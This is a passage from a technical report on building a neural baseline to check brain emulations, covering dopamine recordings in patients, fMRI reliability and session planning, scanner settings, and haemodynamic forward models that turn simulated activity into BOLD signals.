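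Montague, Kishida and colleagues (2016), in *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring*, give a formula for the counterfactual part. If the price changes by r and the patient has invested a share b, the patient gains br. Investing everything would have gained r, so the missed gain is r − br = r(1 − b). The proposal is that dopamine reflects the reward prediction error minus this missed gain. If the patient expected no gain or loss, and both parts count equally, the signal is br − r(1 − b):

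| Share invested | Price change | Actual gain | Missed gain | Predicted signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +10% | +9% | +1% | +8% |
| 20% | +10% | +2% | +8% | −6% |
| 90% | −10% | −9% | −1% | −8% |
| 20% | −10% | −2% | −8% | +6% |

A negative missed gain is a loss the patient avoided. According to the formula, dopamine should fall after a small winning bet, because the patient could have won much more, and rise after a small losing one, because the patient avoided a larger loss.

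The data roughly fit this pattern. Lohrenz and colleagues report that dopamine was higher after positive prediction errors than after negative ones for bets of 90% or more, and lower for bets of 50% or less. For bets in between, there was no significant difference. They excluded large prediction errors from these comparisons, and for small bets they also excluded trials on which the prediction error and the price change had opposite signs. It is unclear how much the result depends on these exclusions.

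Lohrenz and colleagues compared the dopamine results with fMRI scans of 54 healthy people who had played nearly the same game. Unlike dopamine, the BOLD signal in the striatum did not reverse for small bets and was still higher after positive errors. The two groups differed in age and health, which weakens the comparison, but the result suggests that an emulation could match the original person's fMRI responses in the striatum even if its simulated dopamine was wrong.

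Sands, Jiang and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Sub-second fluctuations in extracellular dopamine encode reward and punishment prediction errors*. They studied three patients with essential tremor, a movement disorder that is not thought to affect the dopamine system. The patients chose between symbols that could win or lose them money. Across all trials, dopamine levels did not differ significantly between positive and negative prediction errors (p = 0.24). They did differ on trials with possible rewards (p = 0.016), most clearly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds after the event, but not on trials with possible losses (p = 0.72).

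Sands and colleagues then tried a model in which people learn about rewards and punishments separately. Leaving out expectations about later events, the two errors are

reward error = amount won − expected win

punishment error = amount lost − expected loss

where the amount won is zero if the person loses money, and the amount lost is zero if they win. Sorted in this way, dopamine was lower when a punishment was worse than expected than when it was milder (p = 0.0045), and the difference appeared later, at 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. The model also predicted choices better than the standard one did, both in 11 patients and in 42 healthy volunteers.

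The evidence about behaviour is stronger than the evidence about dopamine. The dopamine tests treat 1,164 events from only three people as independent. The conclusion about punishments also depends on which model is used. When a patient sees the outcome of a symbol that can only lose money, the two models give errors of equal size and opposite sign if their learning rates are equal. The models' different results must therefore come from other events, such as the appearance of the symbols, or from differences in the fitted learning rates.

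The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither found a simple prediction error when all the trials were pooled, but both found one in some conditions, with large bets in one study and possible rewards in the other. They do conflict over small losing bets, after which Kishida and colleagues found that dopamine could rise.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of this. In the investment game, patients could always see what a larger or smaller bet would have earned. In the task Sands and colleagues used, the rejected symbol disappeared and patients never learned what it would have paid, so they had less reason to think about it.

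The patients' illnesses may also have affected the results. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and many patients take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Montague and colleagues cite evidence that serotonin neurons can release dopamine during levodopa treatment. If those neurons signal punishment errors, dopamine levels would mix the two kinds of error and could rise after bad news. But in the simplest version of this idea, dopamine rises when a punishment is worse than expected, and Sands and colleagues found the reverse. Montague and colleagues also mention that ordinary dopamine neurons might calculate both errors, or that a separate group of dopamine neurons might handle the counterfactual one.

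The sensors are a less likely explanation, because both teams used the same voltage sweep and similar statistical models. The best way to tell whether the task or the illness explains the difference would be to give both tasks to the same patients. Until then, builders who wrote either rule into an emulation's dopamine system could be copying something specific to one experiment.

### Offers from people and computers

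Batten and colleagues measured dopamine and serotonin in four people with Parkinson's disease. Their fibre was in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. The patients played the ultimatum game, in which someone proposes how to split $20 and the patient accepts or rejects it. If the patient rejects it, neither gets anything. The patients believed that half the offers came from people and half from a computer. In fact, a program had set all the offers, which ranged from $1 to $9.

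Patients accepted 75% of the computer's offers but 50% of the supposedly human ones. Overall dopamine was higher when they thought they were dealing with people (p = 0.002), while overall serotonin was the same. Within each condition, quick changes in dopamine followed the difference between the current offer and the previous one (p = 0.005). This difference is the prediction error of a learner with a learning rate of 1. Quick changes in serotonin followed the size of the current offer (p = 0.002).

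*Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals* (Davis, Perl and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons that were probably dopaminergic tracked whether an offer was better or worse than the patient had come to expect as normal. The effect was stronger with human partners than with computers. These single-neuron results partly agree with those of Batten and colleagues, who found that human partners raised the overall level of dopamine but did not change its response to offers. The two studies used different games, and only Davis and colleagues' version had norms that changed over time.

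In both studies, the signal depended on who the patient thought was making the offer. An emulation that suspected its partners were programs might respond differently from the original person, even if it cared just as much about fairness.

### Short sessions, few repeats and uncertain units

Parkinson's disease may distort the signals recorded from patients, which is a bigger problem for studying healthy brains than for testing an emulation. An emulation of someone with the disease should reproduce the distortion, so a recording from that person would be the right standard. But most people would have no such recording, and those who did would have one only from wherever their treatment required. None of the dopamine recordings described here came from the accumbens. Kishida and colleagues and Sands and colleagues recorded from the caudate and putamen, higher in the striatum, because those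 regions lay on the surgeon's route to the target.

Recording time is also limited. The dopamine studies could add no more than about half an hour to an operation. Epilepsy patients keep their electrodes for days, but researchers usually test each patient once or twice. In a 2024 experiment by Man and colleagues, for example, ten patients contributed 16 sessions.

Batten and colleagues had an unusual chance to measure dopamine twice in the same patients, who needed two operations 14 to 28 days apart. They did not report how well each patient's two sessions agreed, and four patients would be too few for a useful ICC. The second operation was also on the other side of the brain, so a difference between sessions could come from the location rather than the day. Nobody yet knows whether a person's dopamine responses are more stable than their fMRI responses.

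Uncertain calibration limits what researchers could compare even within one session. If a fibre overestimated every change in dopamine by the same factor, they could cancel the error by dividing one response by another, as they can with a scanner's gain. But the ratio would be wrong if the fibre's sensitivity drifted between the two responses.

The usual way of processing the data also removes information about the size of dopamine changes. Sands and colleagues rescaled each trial separately, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. If dopamine rose by 20 units on one trial and by 10 on another, with the same time course, the rescaled traces would be identical. Rescaling is reasonable for testing whether dopamine goes up or down, but it would destroy the ratio between successive prediction errors, which could reveal a person's learning rate. A baseline would have to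 include the raw currents so that researchers could re-estimate dopamine later with better models.

### Recording the same person for months

Some implants can stay in place and record for months. In responsive deep brain stimulation, the implant monitors field potentials and delivers a pulse when it detects a chosen signal. *Proceedings of the 10th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a trial of this treatment in the nucleus accumbens for people with obesity who binge eat. In earlier mouse experiments, slow rhythms in the accumbens grew stronger when appetite was heightened, and stimulation triggered by these rhythms reduced binge eating.

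*Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists*, a 2026 review, summarises a 2025 case report on one participant in the trial who was also taking tirzepatide, a drug that reduces appetite. In two other participants, who were not taking the drug, slow rhythms of up to 7 cycles per second were stronger during severe preoccupation with food than at other times. In the participant on tirzepatide, this difference was absent in months two to four after the implant, and episodes of severe preoccupation were rarer. Both the difference and the episodes returned in months five to seven, although the participant was on the highest dose.

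These recordings come closer to a lasting baseline than any made during a single operation. They link a signal in the accumbens to something the person wanted in daily life, and track that link as the wanting weakened and returned. The evidence is still thin, because the researchers had less chance of detecting a signal in the early months, when there were few episodes, and one patient's experience cannot show whether the drug caused the change. The implant is also meant to stimulate the accumbens, which could alter the activity it records.

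The case also shows that a baseline could depend heavily on when it was recorded. A recording from month three would have suggested that this person's accumbens did not respond to food preoccupation, but one from month six would have suggested that it did. An emulation might correctly reproduce either result, depending on the state of the brain when it was scanned.

The slow rhythm appeared in all three participants, so it would barely help identify a person on its own. The situations that triggered it might be more distinctive. If one patient's signal rose late at night and another's rose after arguments, an emulation that reproduced its own patient's pattern would have captured something specific to that patient's appetite.

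## Planning the recordings before the scan

Few people will ever have electrodes in the accumbens, so the baseline for a typical volunteer would be mostly fMRI.

### Tasks

Each of the tasks that neuroscientists already use would cover part of what planners want to know.

| Task | What it could reveal | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lotteries with stated odds | Whether the accumbens signal behaves like a prediction error | Most people give the same order of responses |
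| Learning about new symbols | Learning rate and starting expectation | Needs many symbols, because single responses are noisy |
| Looking at many items, then bidding for them | The person's pattern of tastes | Scans predicted choices for only about half of participants |
| Waiting to win money | Response to the prospect of money | Low reliability between sessions |
| Choices that can end in losses | What the person avoids, and whether a signal tracks value or salience | The striatum may not signal some errors about pain |
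| Imagining meetings with acquaintances | How the person learns to like people | Researchers have tested only the group average |

If time is short, planners should probably prioritize the symbol and bidding tasks. Both let researchers compare responses within one session, which cancels the scanner's gain, and an emulation of an average brain would probably get some of the results wrong. The task of waiting to win money is still worth a few minutes of each session, because researchers could compare the volunteer with the many other people who have done it and see how unusual the volunteer is.

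### Things that matter to the person

The baseline should include things the person cares about, such as a hobby, a charity or a friend's approval, as well as snacks and small sums of money. Snacks and money are easy to standardise, but few people would worry if an emulation lost its preference for a particular snack. The volunteer and their relatives could list what the volunteer cares about separately, because people forget things and sometimes describe the person they would like to be.

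Volunteers have reason to bid honestly only if their bids have consequences. At the end of a session, a computer could pick one trial at random and the researchers could carry it out by paying for an afternoon's sailing or making the donation. Researchers can't deliver some goods, such as a daughter's happiness, but they may be able to deliver part of them. They could offer the same $50 to the volunteer, to the daughter's education fund and to a stranger's child. If the volunteer's response was largest for the daughter and the emulation's was largest for itself, that would be more worrying than if the emulation had a weaker response to money in general.

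Personal items such as a photograph of the family dog are familiar as well as loved, so a response to them could reflect either. The set therefore also needs things that the person knows equally well but is indifferent to or dislikes, such as the dentist's waiting room. Other people should do the same tasks with the same items on the same scanner, because without their recordings nobody could later check that the emulation resembles the original more than it resembles a stranger. A spouse or sibling would be an especially demanding comparison, since they know many of the same places and people.

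### Trials and sessions

In the Night Owls study, Mattoni and colleagues tested how the number of trials affected agreement between two halves of a session's data. Agreement improved up to about 25 reward trials for the ventral striatum and about 20 for the whole-brain reward signature, then levelled off. Because a contrast also needs control trials, they recommend nearly 50 trials in total. Many studies use only 10 to 20 trials per run.

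Fifty trials take roughly ten minutes. Further recording time would be better used on another task or another day, because extra trials in one session don't account for differences between days.

The number of days depends on the ICC. Averaging k sessions leaves the variance between people unchanged and divides the variance within each person by k. If one session has an ICC of R, the average of k sessions has a reliability of

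Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. Rearranging it gives the number of sessions needed to reach a target reliability T:

k = T(1 − R) / (R(1 − T))

For a target reliability of 0.9, the usual minimum for interpreting one person's result, the formula becomes 9(1 − R)/R. An ICC of 0.15 therefore requires 9 × 0.85/0.15 = 51 sessions.

| ICC of one session | An example of a measure at that level | Sessions to reach 0.7 | Sessions to reach 0.8 | Sessions to reach 0.9 |
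|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Ventral striatum, highest Night Owls estimate | 14 | 23 | 51 |
| 0.35 | Reward signature in the Night Owls card task | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.40 | Average across many kinds of fMRI task | 4 | 6 | 14 |

At the Night Owls' pace of one session every three or four days, 51 sessions would take about six months and 17 would take about two months. Finding a more reliable measure would save far more time than scanning faster.

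The formula assumes that fluctuations in different sessions are independent. If fourteen sessions took place within two weeks when the person was unhappy, that mood would affect all of them, and their average would be less reliable than the formula predicts.

### Covering different states instead of averaging over them

Averaging across sessions reduces noise, but it also hides real changes in the person. Suppose someone's striatal response to a reward is 0.8% after a good night's sleep and 0.2% after a bad one. If half the sessions follow bad nights, the average is 0.5%, which the person never produces in either state. Against that average, a faithful emulation that produced 0.2% when tired would appear to fail, while a crude one that always produced 0.5% would appear perfect.

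It would be better to predict the response from the person's state, adding sleep, hunger and medication to mood and alertness. For this purpose, the spread of states matters as much as the number of sessions. The standard error of the estimated effect of mood is roughly

σ / (s√n)

where σ is the leftover noise, s is the standard deviation of the person's mood across sessions and n is the number of sessions. Doubling the spread of moods improves the estimate as much as quadrupling the number of sessions.

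People can differ greatly in how much their mood varies. On a mood questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, the steadiest of the four Night Owls had a standard deviation of 2.0 and the most changeable had 6.6. If noise were equal, the steadiest participant would need nearly eleven times as many sessions as the most changeable one to estimate the effect of one point of mood with the same precision.

States also need to vary separately. If the volunteer is always hungry when tired, no analysis can separate the two effects. One solution is to record every combination of rested or short of sleep, fed or hungry, and morning or evening, which makes eight. Three sessions of each come to 24, so each effect can be estimated by comparing 12 sessions with the other 12. Differences among the three sessions of the same combination give some idea of how much the response varies for other reasons.

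Because moods can't be scheduled, the volunteer could rate their mood on a phone several times a day, and the researchers could invite them in at short notice on unusually good or bad days. Mattoni and colleagues suggest combining scans with ratings from daily life for a similar reason. If the volunteer takes medication, the researchers can hold sessions at different times after a normal dose. Stopping the drug would need a medical reason, not just the wish for a baseline.

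### Scanner settings

The ventral striatum and the vmPFC are both awkward to scan, and settings that help with one can harm the other.

The main advantage of multiband scanning is speed. *Multiband acquisition sequences for fMRI* explains that a multiband factor of four captures four slices at once, so scanning the whole volume takes a quarter of the time. *Caltech Conte Center, a multimodal data resource for exploring social cognition* reports that, after adjusting for voxel size and scanning time, the signal-to-noise ratio was 2.5 to 3 times higher than in ordinary scans. But that figure is an average over the whole brain, and the scanner has most trouble separating simultaneous slices near the centre, far from its receiving coils.

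The ventral striatum is near the centre of the brain. Srirangarajan and colleagues scanned 12 people with each of the three settings below while they waited to win money. The accumbens column compares a possible gain of $5 with no gain, and the medial prefrontal column compares the outcomes.

| Multiband factor | Time per image | Accumbens effect, in standard deviations | Medial prefrontal effect, in standard deviations |
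|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary scanning) | 2 seconds | 1.98 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.5 seconds | 1.77 | 1.09 |
| 8 | 0.5 seconds | 1.21 | 0.88 |

The signal loss from multiband scanning was significant in the accumbens but not in prefrontal, visual or motor areas. Filtering out the fast noise afterwards did not restore the accumbens signal. Srirangarajan and colleagues recommend ordinary single-band scanning, or at least a low multiband factor. The blood response is slow, so taking images two seconds apart would lose little in a baseline recording of the ventral striatum.

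The vmPFC has a different problem. It lies above air-filled sinuses, which distort the magnetic field and make the signal fade before the scanner reads it. The scanner reads the signal after a short delay called the echo time, TE. If the signal fades with a time constant T2*, the change that blood oxygen produces is proportional to

TE × e^(−TE/T2*)

which is largest when TE equals T2*. Suppose T2* is 45 milliseconds in most of the cortex but 20 in part of the vmPFC. An echo time of 45 would be ideal for most of the cortex but would capture only 64% of the best possible signal change in that part of the vmPFC. An echo time of 30 would capture more than 90% in both.

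Multi-echo scanning reads the signal at several delays, so researchers don't have to choose one. Fazal, Gomez and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of multiband and multiband multiecho gradient‐echo EPI for task fMRI*, explain that it improves sensitivity where the signal drops out but reduces speed and resolution. It may also harm signals from deep in the brain. Halai, Henson and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the effect of multi-gradient echo and multi-band fMRI*, found weaker activation in central regions with multi-echo scanning, although they still consider combining it with multiband a promising default for most of the brain. In the Night Owls study, using four echoes instead of one did not make reward responses more reliable.

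A 7-tesla scanner can resolve smaller structures, but its stronger field also increases distortion near the sinuses. *Optimising 7T‐fMRI for Imaging Regions of Magnetic Susceptibility* also states that the evidence is unclear on whether multiband helps with task experiments.

Planners could try two or three settings on the volunteer before the baseline starts, using the same reward task, because they can't tell from the published averages which settings suit one person's head. If no compromise works for both the striatum and the vmPFC, they could use ordinary scanning for tasks aimed at the striatum and multi-echo scanning for tasks aimed at the vmPFC.

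Once researchers have chosen the settings, they should keep them fixed, since Srirangarajan and colleagues warn that switching partway could reduce reliability. Hospitals replace scanners over the years, so the volunteer may need several sessions on both the old machine and the new one. Ageing is another complication because T2* changes with age, according to slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH, 2026). Multi-echo scanning records how quickly the signal fades, so researchers could measure this change directly.

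### Surgery on a healthy person

Electrodes could provide data that fMRI can't, such as the firing of single neurons or rapid estimates of dopamine. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, acknowledges that detailed recordings from living brains are still difficult to collect, although methods of mapping the brain's structure have improved greatly.

One healthy person has already had such an operation. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to implant electrodes in his brain so that he could study speech. He temporarily lost the ability to speak, and doctors removed much of the hardware within months because of complications.

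Ethics boards let healthy volunteers take some risks for research, but brain surgery to implant an electrode can cause bleeding, infection or a stroke, and a healthy volunteer has no illness for it to treat. The volunteer could benefit from a better check on an emulation that they hope will continue their life, which would be a serious argument for the surgery if human emulation worked. For now that benefit is speculative, and the recording would come from a few points on a few days. The electrode would also damage some of the tissue that the microscopes later had to map.

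This evidence does not justify surgery purely to record a baseline. Animal experiments could change that by showing that electrode recordings reveal faults in an emulation that other methods miss. Meanwhile, planners could ask people who already need electrodes for epilepsy or Parkinson's disease whether they would do the baseline tasks during their treatment.

Someone close to death might reasonably accept more surgical risk than a healthy 40-year-old. But they might be too ill to do the tasks properly, and it would be harder to be sure they had consented freely.

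### A log for replaying each session

An ordinary fMRI dataset contains enough information to repeat the analysis. To repeat the experience, operators would need to know everything that reached the person's senses and anything about their condition that could alter the response. The log for each session should include:

- The stimuli: the actual image and sound files, their size, brightness and volume, the exact wording of the instructions, and the noise of the scanner.
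- The timing: when each stimulus really appeared, measured with a light sensor on the screen. Many tasks vary the gaps between trials at random, and the log must contain the gaps that occurred, not just the rule for generating them.
- The responses: every button press, including late and mistaken ones, and every outcome the person saw.
- The eyes: where the person looked, when they blinked and how wide their pupils were.
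- The body: hours slept, time since the last meal, heart rate, breathing, temperature and head movement, together with the dose and time of every drug. The Night Owls reported only whether they had consumed caffeine in the previous four hours, which would not be enough to simulate its effect.
- Recent history: earlier trials and sessions, and what had happened to the person that day. A promotion or a quarrel that morning could change what they expected or wanted.
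- Beliefs about the task: whether the person thought that the money was real and that the partner was human.

Adaptive tasks need particular care because they adjust to the player's performance. If the emulation were slightly slower than the original person, the program that ran the Night Owls' money task would relax the time limit, and the two would see different sequences of wins. Operators could use the log to show the emulation the original's outcomes instead, although the emulation might notice if a slow press won or a fast one lost.

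### Blood vessels and electrode positions

A forward model also needs measurements of the instruments and of how the body affects the signal between the neurons and the scanner. For fMRI, the main unknown is how strongly the blood vessels respond. In a common test, the person holds their breath for about 15 seconds. Carbon dioxide builds up and widens the vessels while neural activity changes relatively little, so the change in signal comes mostly from the vessels.

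Suppose that over ten years someone's measured striatal response to winning falls from 0.6% to 0.4%, while their response to holding their breath falls from 3% to 2%. Dividing the first response by the second gives 0.2 both times, which suggests that the blood vessels have changed but the neural response to winning has not. This correction is rough, partly because people don't hold their breath equally well each time, but the breath-holding takes only a few minutes and the volunteer could do it in every session. Without the correction, the effect of caffeine, which narrows blood vessels, could be mistaken for a loss of interest in money.

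The log should record the exact position of every electrode contact. Surgical teams usually find the contacts on a CT scan and align it with an MRI scan taken before the operation. The brain can shift slightly while the skull is open, so a scan taken afterwards is better evidence of position than the surgeon's plan. If an electrode left a visible track, researchers might later find it in the microscope images and locate the contacts more exactly. They should also keep the raw voltages or currents, the filter settings, the location of the reference contact and, for chemical sensors, the fibre itself.

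### The gap between the last recording and the scan

Synapses change whenever a person learns something, so the scanned brain will differ from the one that produced the baseline. The person may also have retired, lost a partner or become religious in the meantime. A mismatch could mean that the emulation is wrong or that the person had changed before the scan.

The gap also limits the value of a very precise baseline. Suppose one session measures a person's typical response with a random error of 0.3, and that response drifts at random by about 0.1 in a year, or 0.2 over four years. Averaging 51 sessions reduces the measurement error to 0.3/√51 ≈ 0.04, but four years of drift bring the total error to √(0.04² + 0.2²), or about 0.20. With ten sessions, the total would have been 0.22. The other 41 sessions would hardly have helped, but saving a few of them for later years could have reduced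 the error from drift.

A sensible schedule would therefore begin with a concentrated set of sessions and continue with shorter ones every few months for as long as the volunteer is willing. Between scans, the volunteer could bid for the same personal items at home. If bids for sailing had fallen steadily for two years, the emulation should respond less strongly to sailing.

The last sessions would be the closest to the scan but might be the hardest to interpret. Dopamine signalling tends to weaken with age. Illness can dull appetite and interest, and delirium is common in the last days of life. Doctors often treat nausea or delirium with haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors. Opioids act directly on the reward system. They also slow breathing, which raises carbon dioxide and widens blood vessels.

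Even so, a faithful emulation should match the late recordings first, because they come from nearly the same brain in nearly the same condition. Operators could also remove the simulated haloperidol and see whether the emulation's responses move back towards the healthier baseline recorded years before. They would probably not return completely, since removing a drug does not replace lost neurons.

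People who die suddenly would have no late baseline, which is another reason to keep recording while they are well.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

The largest current effort of this kind is the Stanford Digital Brain Project, a plan announced in November 2026 to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging. The recording will take five years, according to The Transmitter. *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026) reports that, as of 11 November, the team was still waiting for an ethics board's approval to recruit.

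Participants will use both a 7-tesla fMRI scanner and a wearable helmet for magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The helmet records activity to the millisecond but locates it less precisely than fMRI does. It would add useful data to a baseline for the cortex, but the accumbens is so deep that its magnetic fields are very weak by the time they reach the scalp.

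With about 140 hours per person, the project could easily fit in the 24 sessions suggested above, but it is unclear whether it will record reward signals. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) announces ten research campaigns but describes only the first, in which participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced. Monitor's *Znanstveniki gradijo računalniški model človeških možganov*, a Slovenian news report, lists perception, memory, language, movement and decision-making as processes the project will cover. The work on decision-making may well include rewards, but none of these accounts mentions a reward task.

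Even a campaign devoted to reward might be too short. If the time were split equally among the ten campaigns, and within each campaign between the two machines, every participant would spend about seven hours per campaign in the fMRI scanner, or roughly five 90-minute sessions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, five sessions would raise an ICC from 0.15 to 0.47, or from 0.35 to 0.73.

A smaller project, Individual Brain Charting, already includes reward processing among its wide range of tasks. It began in 2014 and has scanned 11 people, many of whom now have close to 40 hours of data, according to EBRAINS's *Individual Brain Charting*. The variety of tasks is its strength, but it leaves less time to repeat any one task when participants are in different moods.

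Stanford could still make a human baseline much easier to plan. The institute intends to share its tasks, protocols and data. It will also test its models on conditions they were not trained on, which anyone checking an emulation would have to do too. If one of the nine other campaigns repeated a reward task across many days, researchers could learn which measures are stable enough to use.

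## Computing the fMRI and electrode signals an emulation would produce

A finished baseline would consist of scanner images, voltages and sensor currents, whereas an emulation's raw output would be a record of simulated events, such as which neurons fired, which synapses were active and how much dopamine each nerve ending released.

Measurements such as fMRI and field potentials both pool and distort neural activity (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, 2026), so each instrument needs its own forward model. For fMRI, the model has to describe blood vessels; for an electrode, how electric current spreads through tissue; and for a chemical sensor, how dopamine builds up and disappears.

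### From synapses to blood oxygen

When synapses become more active, nearby cells release chemicals that widen the small arteries, so more blood flows in. The veins downstream swell. *A tutorial on group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* (2019) compares them to a balloon that inflates and then pushes blood out faster. The extra blood usually brings more oxygen than the tissue uses, so the veins end up with less deoxyhaemoglobin (haemoglobin that has given up its oxygen). Deoxyhaemoglobin disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, so the BOLD signal rises when there is less of it.

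The Balloon-Windkessel model turns this sequence into equations. *Robust and Sparse Group Dynamic Causal Modeling via Student-t Parametric Empirical Bayes* (2026) gives a standard form:

ds/dt = z − κs − γ(f − 1)

df/dt = s

τ dv/dt = f − v^(1/α)

τ dq/dt = f × E(f)/ρ − v^(1/α) × q/v, where E(f) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^(1/f)

y = V₀[k₁(1 − q) + k₂(1 − q/v) + k₃(1 − v)]

The first two equations describe blood flow, the next two describe the veins, and the last gives the BOLD signal. The values below come from *Bridging functional and anatomical neural connectivity through cluster synchronization*. The α and γ here are not the learning rate and discount factor in the learning equations.

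| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| z | Neural activity in the voxel or region | From the emulation |
| s | Signal that widens the blood vessels | Calculated |
| f | Blood flowing in, relative to rest | Calculated |
| v | Volume of blood in the veins, relative to rest | Calculated |
| q | Deoxyhaemoglobin in the veins, relative to rest | Calculated |
| y | BOLD signal, as a fractional change from rest | Calculated |
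| κ | How fast the widening signal fades | 0.65 per second |
| γ | Strength of the feedback that returns flow to normal | 0.41 per second |
| τ | Average time blood takes to pass through the veins | 0.98 seconds |
| α | Stiffness of the veins (Grubb's exponent) | 0.32 |
| ρ | Share of the blood's oxygen that tissue removes at rest | 0.34 |
| E(f) | The same share when blood flow is f | Calculated |
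| V₀ | Share of the tissue's volume taken up by venous blood at rest | 0.02 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃ | Constants for the scanner and the blood | 2.38, 2 and 0.48 |

If the activity z holds steady at 0.123, the flow settles at 1 + 0.123/0.41 = 1.3, a rise of 30%. The tissue removes 27% of the oxygen in the blood instead of 34%. The veins swell by 9%, deoxyhaemoglobin falls by 12%, and the BOLD signal rises by 1.29%.

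If the activity doubles, the rise in the BOLD signal grows from 1.29% to 2.19%, which is only 1.7 times as much. This curvature distorts learning rates estimated from the ratio of two responses. A person with a learning rate of 0.5 has half as large a prediction error on the second win as on the first. If steady activity followed those errors at the levels in this example, the BOLD ratio would be 1.29/2.19 = 0.59, and the learning rate would appear to be 1 − 0.59 = 0.41. Smaller responses are less distorted. But an emulation's raw activity would give a ratio of 0.5, so comparing it directly with the scan could make a faithful emulation look like a faster learner than the person.

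Some constants in the BOLD equation also depend on the scanner. In the version that *Comparing hemodynamic models with DCM* (Stephan, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2007) helped to establish, k₁ and k₂ are proportional to the scanner's echo time. *Embedding Task-Based Neural Models into a Connectome-Based Model of the Cerebral Cortex* lists one of the quantities used to calculate them for a 1.5-tesla scanner, so operators would have to recalculate it for a baseline recorded at 3 or 7 tesla. Lu and colleagues use a version of the equation without the k₃ term for their digital brain. With the other constants unchanged, that version would give 1.38% instead of 1.29% for the same activity.

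### A shortcut, and the effect of a delay

Many researchers replace the equations with the haemodynamic response function, the blood-response curve h from the value regression. To predict the signal, they place a copy of the curve at every moment of activity, scale it by the amount of activity and add the copies together. This operation is called convolution:

y(t) = h(0)z(t) + h(1)z(t − 1) + h(2)z(t − 2) + …

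Here h(1) is the height of the curve one time step after a burst. The Virtual Brain, a widely used simulator, offers both methods, and so does the faster version described in *TVB C++* (2024). Convolution is quicker and needs fewer assumptions about blood vessels, but it can't reproduce the curvature in the example above, because it always doubles the signal when the activity doubles.

The result depends heavily on when the curve peaks. Suppose a cue promises money but the money fails to arrive four seconds later. The cue causes a prediction error of +1 and the missing money an error of −1. In one person, the blood response to an error of 1 follows the curve

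h(t) = (t/5)⁵ × e^(5 − t)

which peaks at 1% after five seconds. Another person's curve has the same shape but starts two seconds later. Both people have identical neural activity.

| Seconds after the cue | Signal if the response peaks at 5 seconds | Signal if it peaks at 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| 6 | 0.71% | 0.89% |
| 8 | −0.37% | 0.71% |
| 10 | −0.70% | −0.37% |
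| 12 | −0.45% | −0.70% |

The two signals have opposite signs at eight seconds and correlate at only 0.54 over these six images. Even a perfect emulation could therefore look wrong if its operators gave it another person's delay.

In the Balloon-Windkessel model, the delay comes partly from feedback in the blood vessels. *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function, and Implications for Granger Causality* describes blood flow as a damped oscillation with a natural period of about 11 seconds. With the values in the table, flow peaks 1.9 seconds after a brief burst of activity and drops below its resting level after 5.7 seconds. Halving γ to about 0.2 delays the peak to 2.5 seconds.

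### What a wiring map leaves out

An emulation's builders could not read γ or the other blood-vessel values from a wiring diagram. Electron microscope images would show the vessels, but not how quickly they widened when the person was alive. Bae and Cha (2025) note in *CausalMamba* that the response function differs between people and between regions of one brain. Operators therefore could not take the function measured in the visual cortex, where a flashing light produces a clear response, and use it for the accumbens. The breath-holding test in the baseline would help with the strength of the response but much less with its timing.

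Operators would also have to decide which neural activity to feed into the equations. *BOLD Monitoring in the Neural Simulator ANNarchy* refers to it only as an input signal, and modellers choose different ones. *Bridging functional and anatomical neural connectivity* adds excitatory and inhibitory activity together. *TVB C++* uses the firing rate of excitatory neurons, and *Evolution With Purpose* (Shahrzad, Gajawelli and colleagues, 2026) uses activity at excitatory synapses. If inhibition rose as much as excitation fell, the summed signal would stay the same, but a signal based on excitation alone would drop.

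This choice is especially important for the ventral striatum, because nearly all of its neurons are inhibitory. A rule based on the firing of local excitatory neurons would produce almost no signal in the accumbens, but one based on excitatory synapses could still work, since the accumbens receives many excitatory connections from the cortex and elsewhere.

In *Neural correlates of blood flow measured by ultrasound*, Nunez-Elizalde, Krumin and colleagues (2022) recorded neurons and blood flow at the same time in awake mice. They could predict blood flow closely by smoothing the firing of local neurons over about three seconds. Probable inhibitory neurons gave particularly good predictions, which counts against using excitatory firing alone.

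In *Brainwide blood volume reflects opposing neural populations*, Agnès Landemard, Matteo Carandini and colleagues have since found that local firing predicts blood volume much better when neurons are split into two groups than when their firing is added into a single total. One group fires more when a mouse becomes alert, the other fires less, and each has its own relationship to blood volume. The Transmitter's *Arousal neurons' activity explains brain's blood flow dynamics in mice* reports that the recordings covered almost 19,000 neurons, and that the same two relationships worked across brain regions and in both sleep and waking. The regions appeared to differ mainly because they contained different proportions of the two groups.

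This would make a forward model easier to build. Operators could let the emulation become drowsy and then alert, sort its simulated neurons into the two groups, and use one set of equations for the whole brain. But nobody has yet shown that the relationships hold in people.

Alertness also affects blood vessels through norepinephrine, a neuromodulator that can narrow them. In *The neurovascular impulse response function differentially reflects intrinsic neuromodulation across cortical regions*, Rauscher, Fomin-Thunemann and colleagues imaged the cortex of awake mice and tried to predict changes in blood volume. With one response function for every area, the predictions correlated with the measurements at only 0.32. Letting the function vary from place to place raised the correlation to 0.39, and adding norepinephrine raised it to 0.60. When the researchers shifted the norepinephrine recordings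 in time, out of alignment with the other data, the correlation fell to 0.37.

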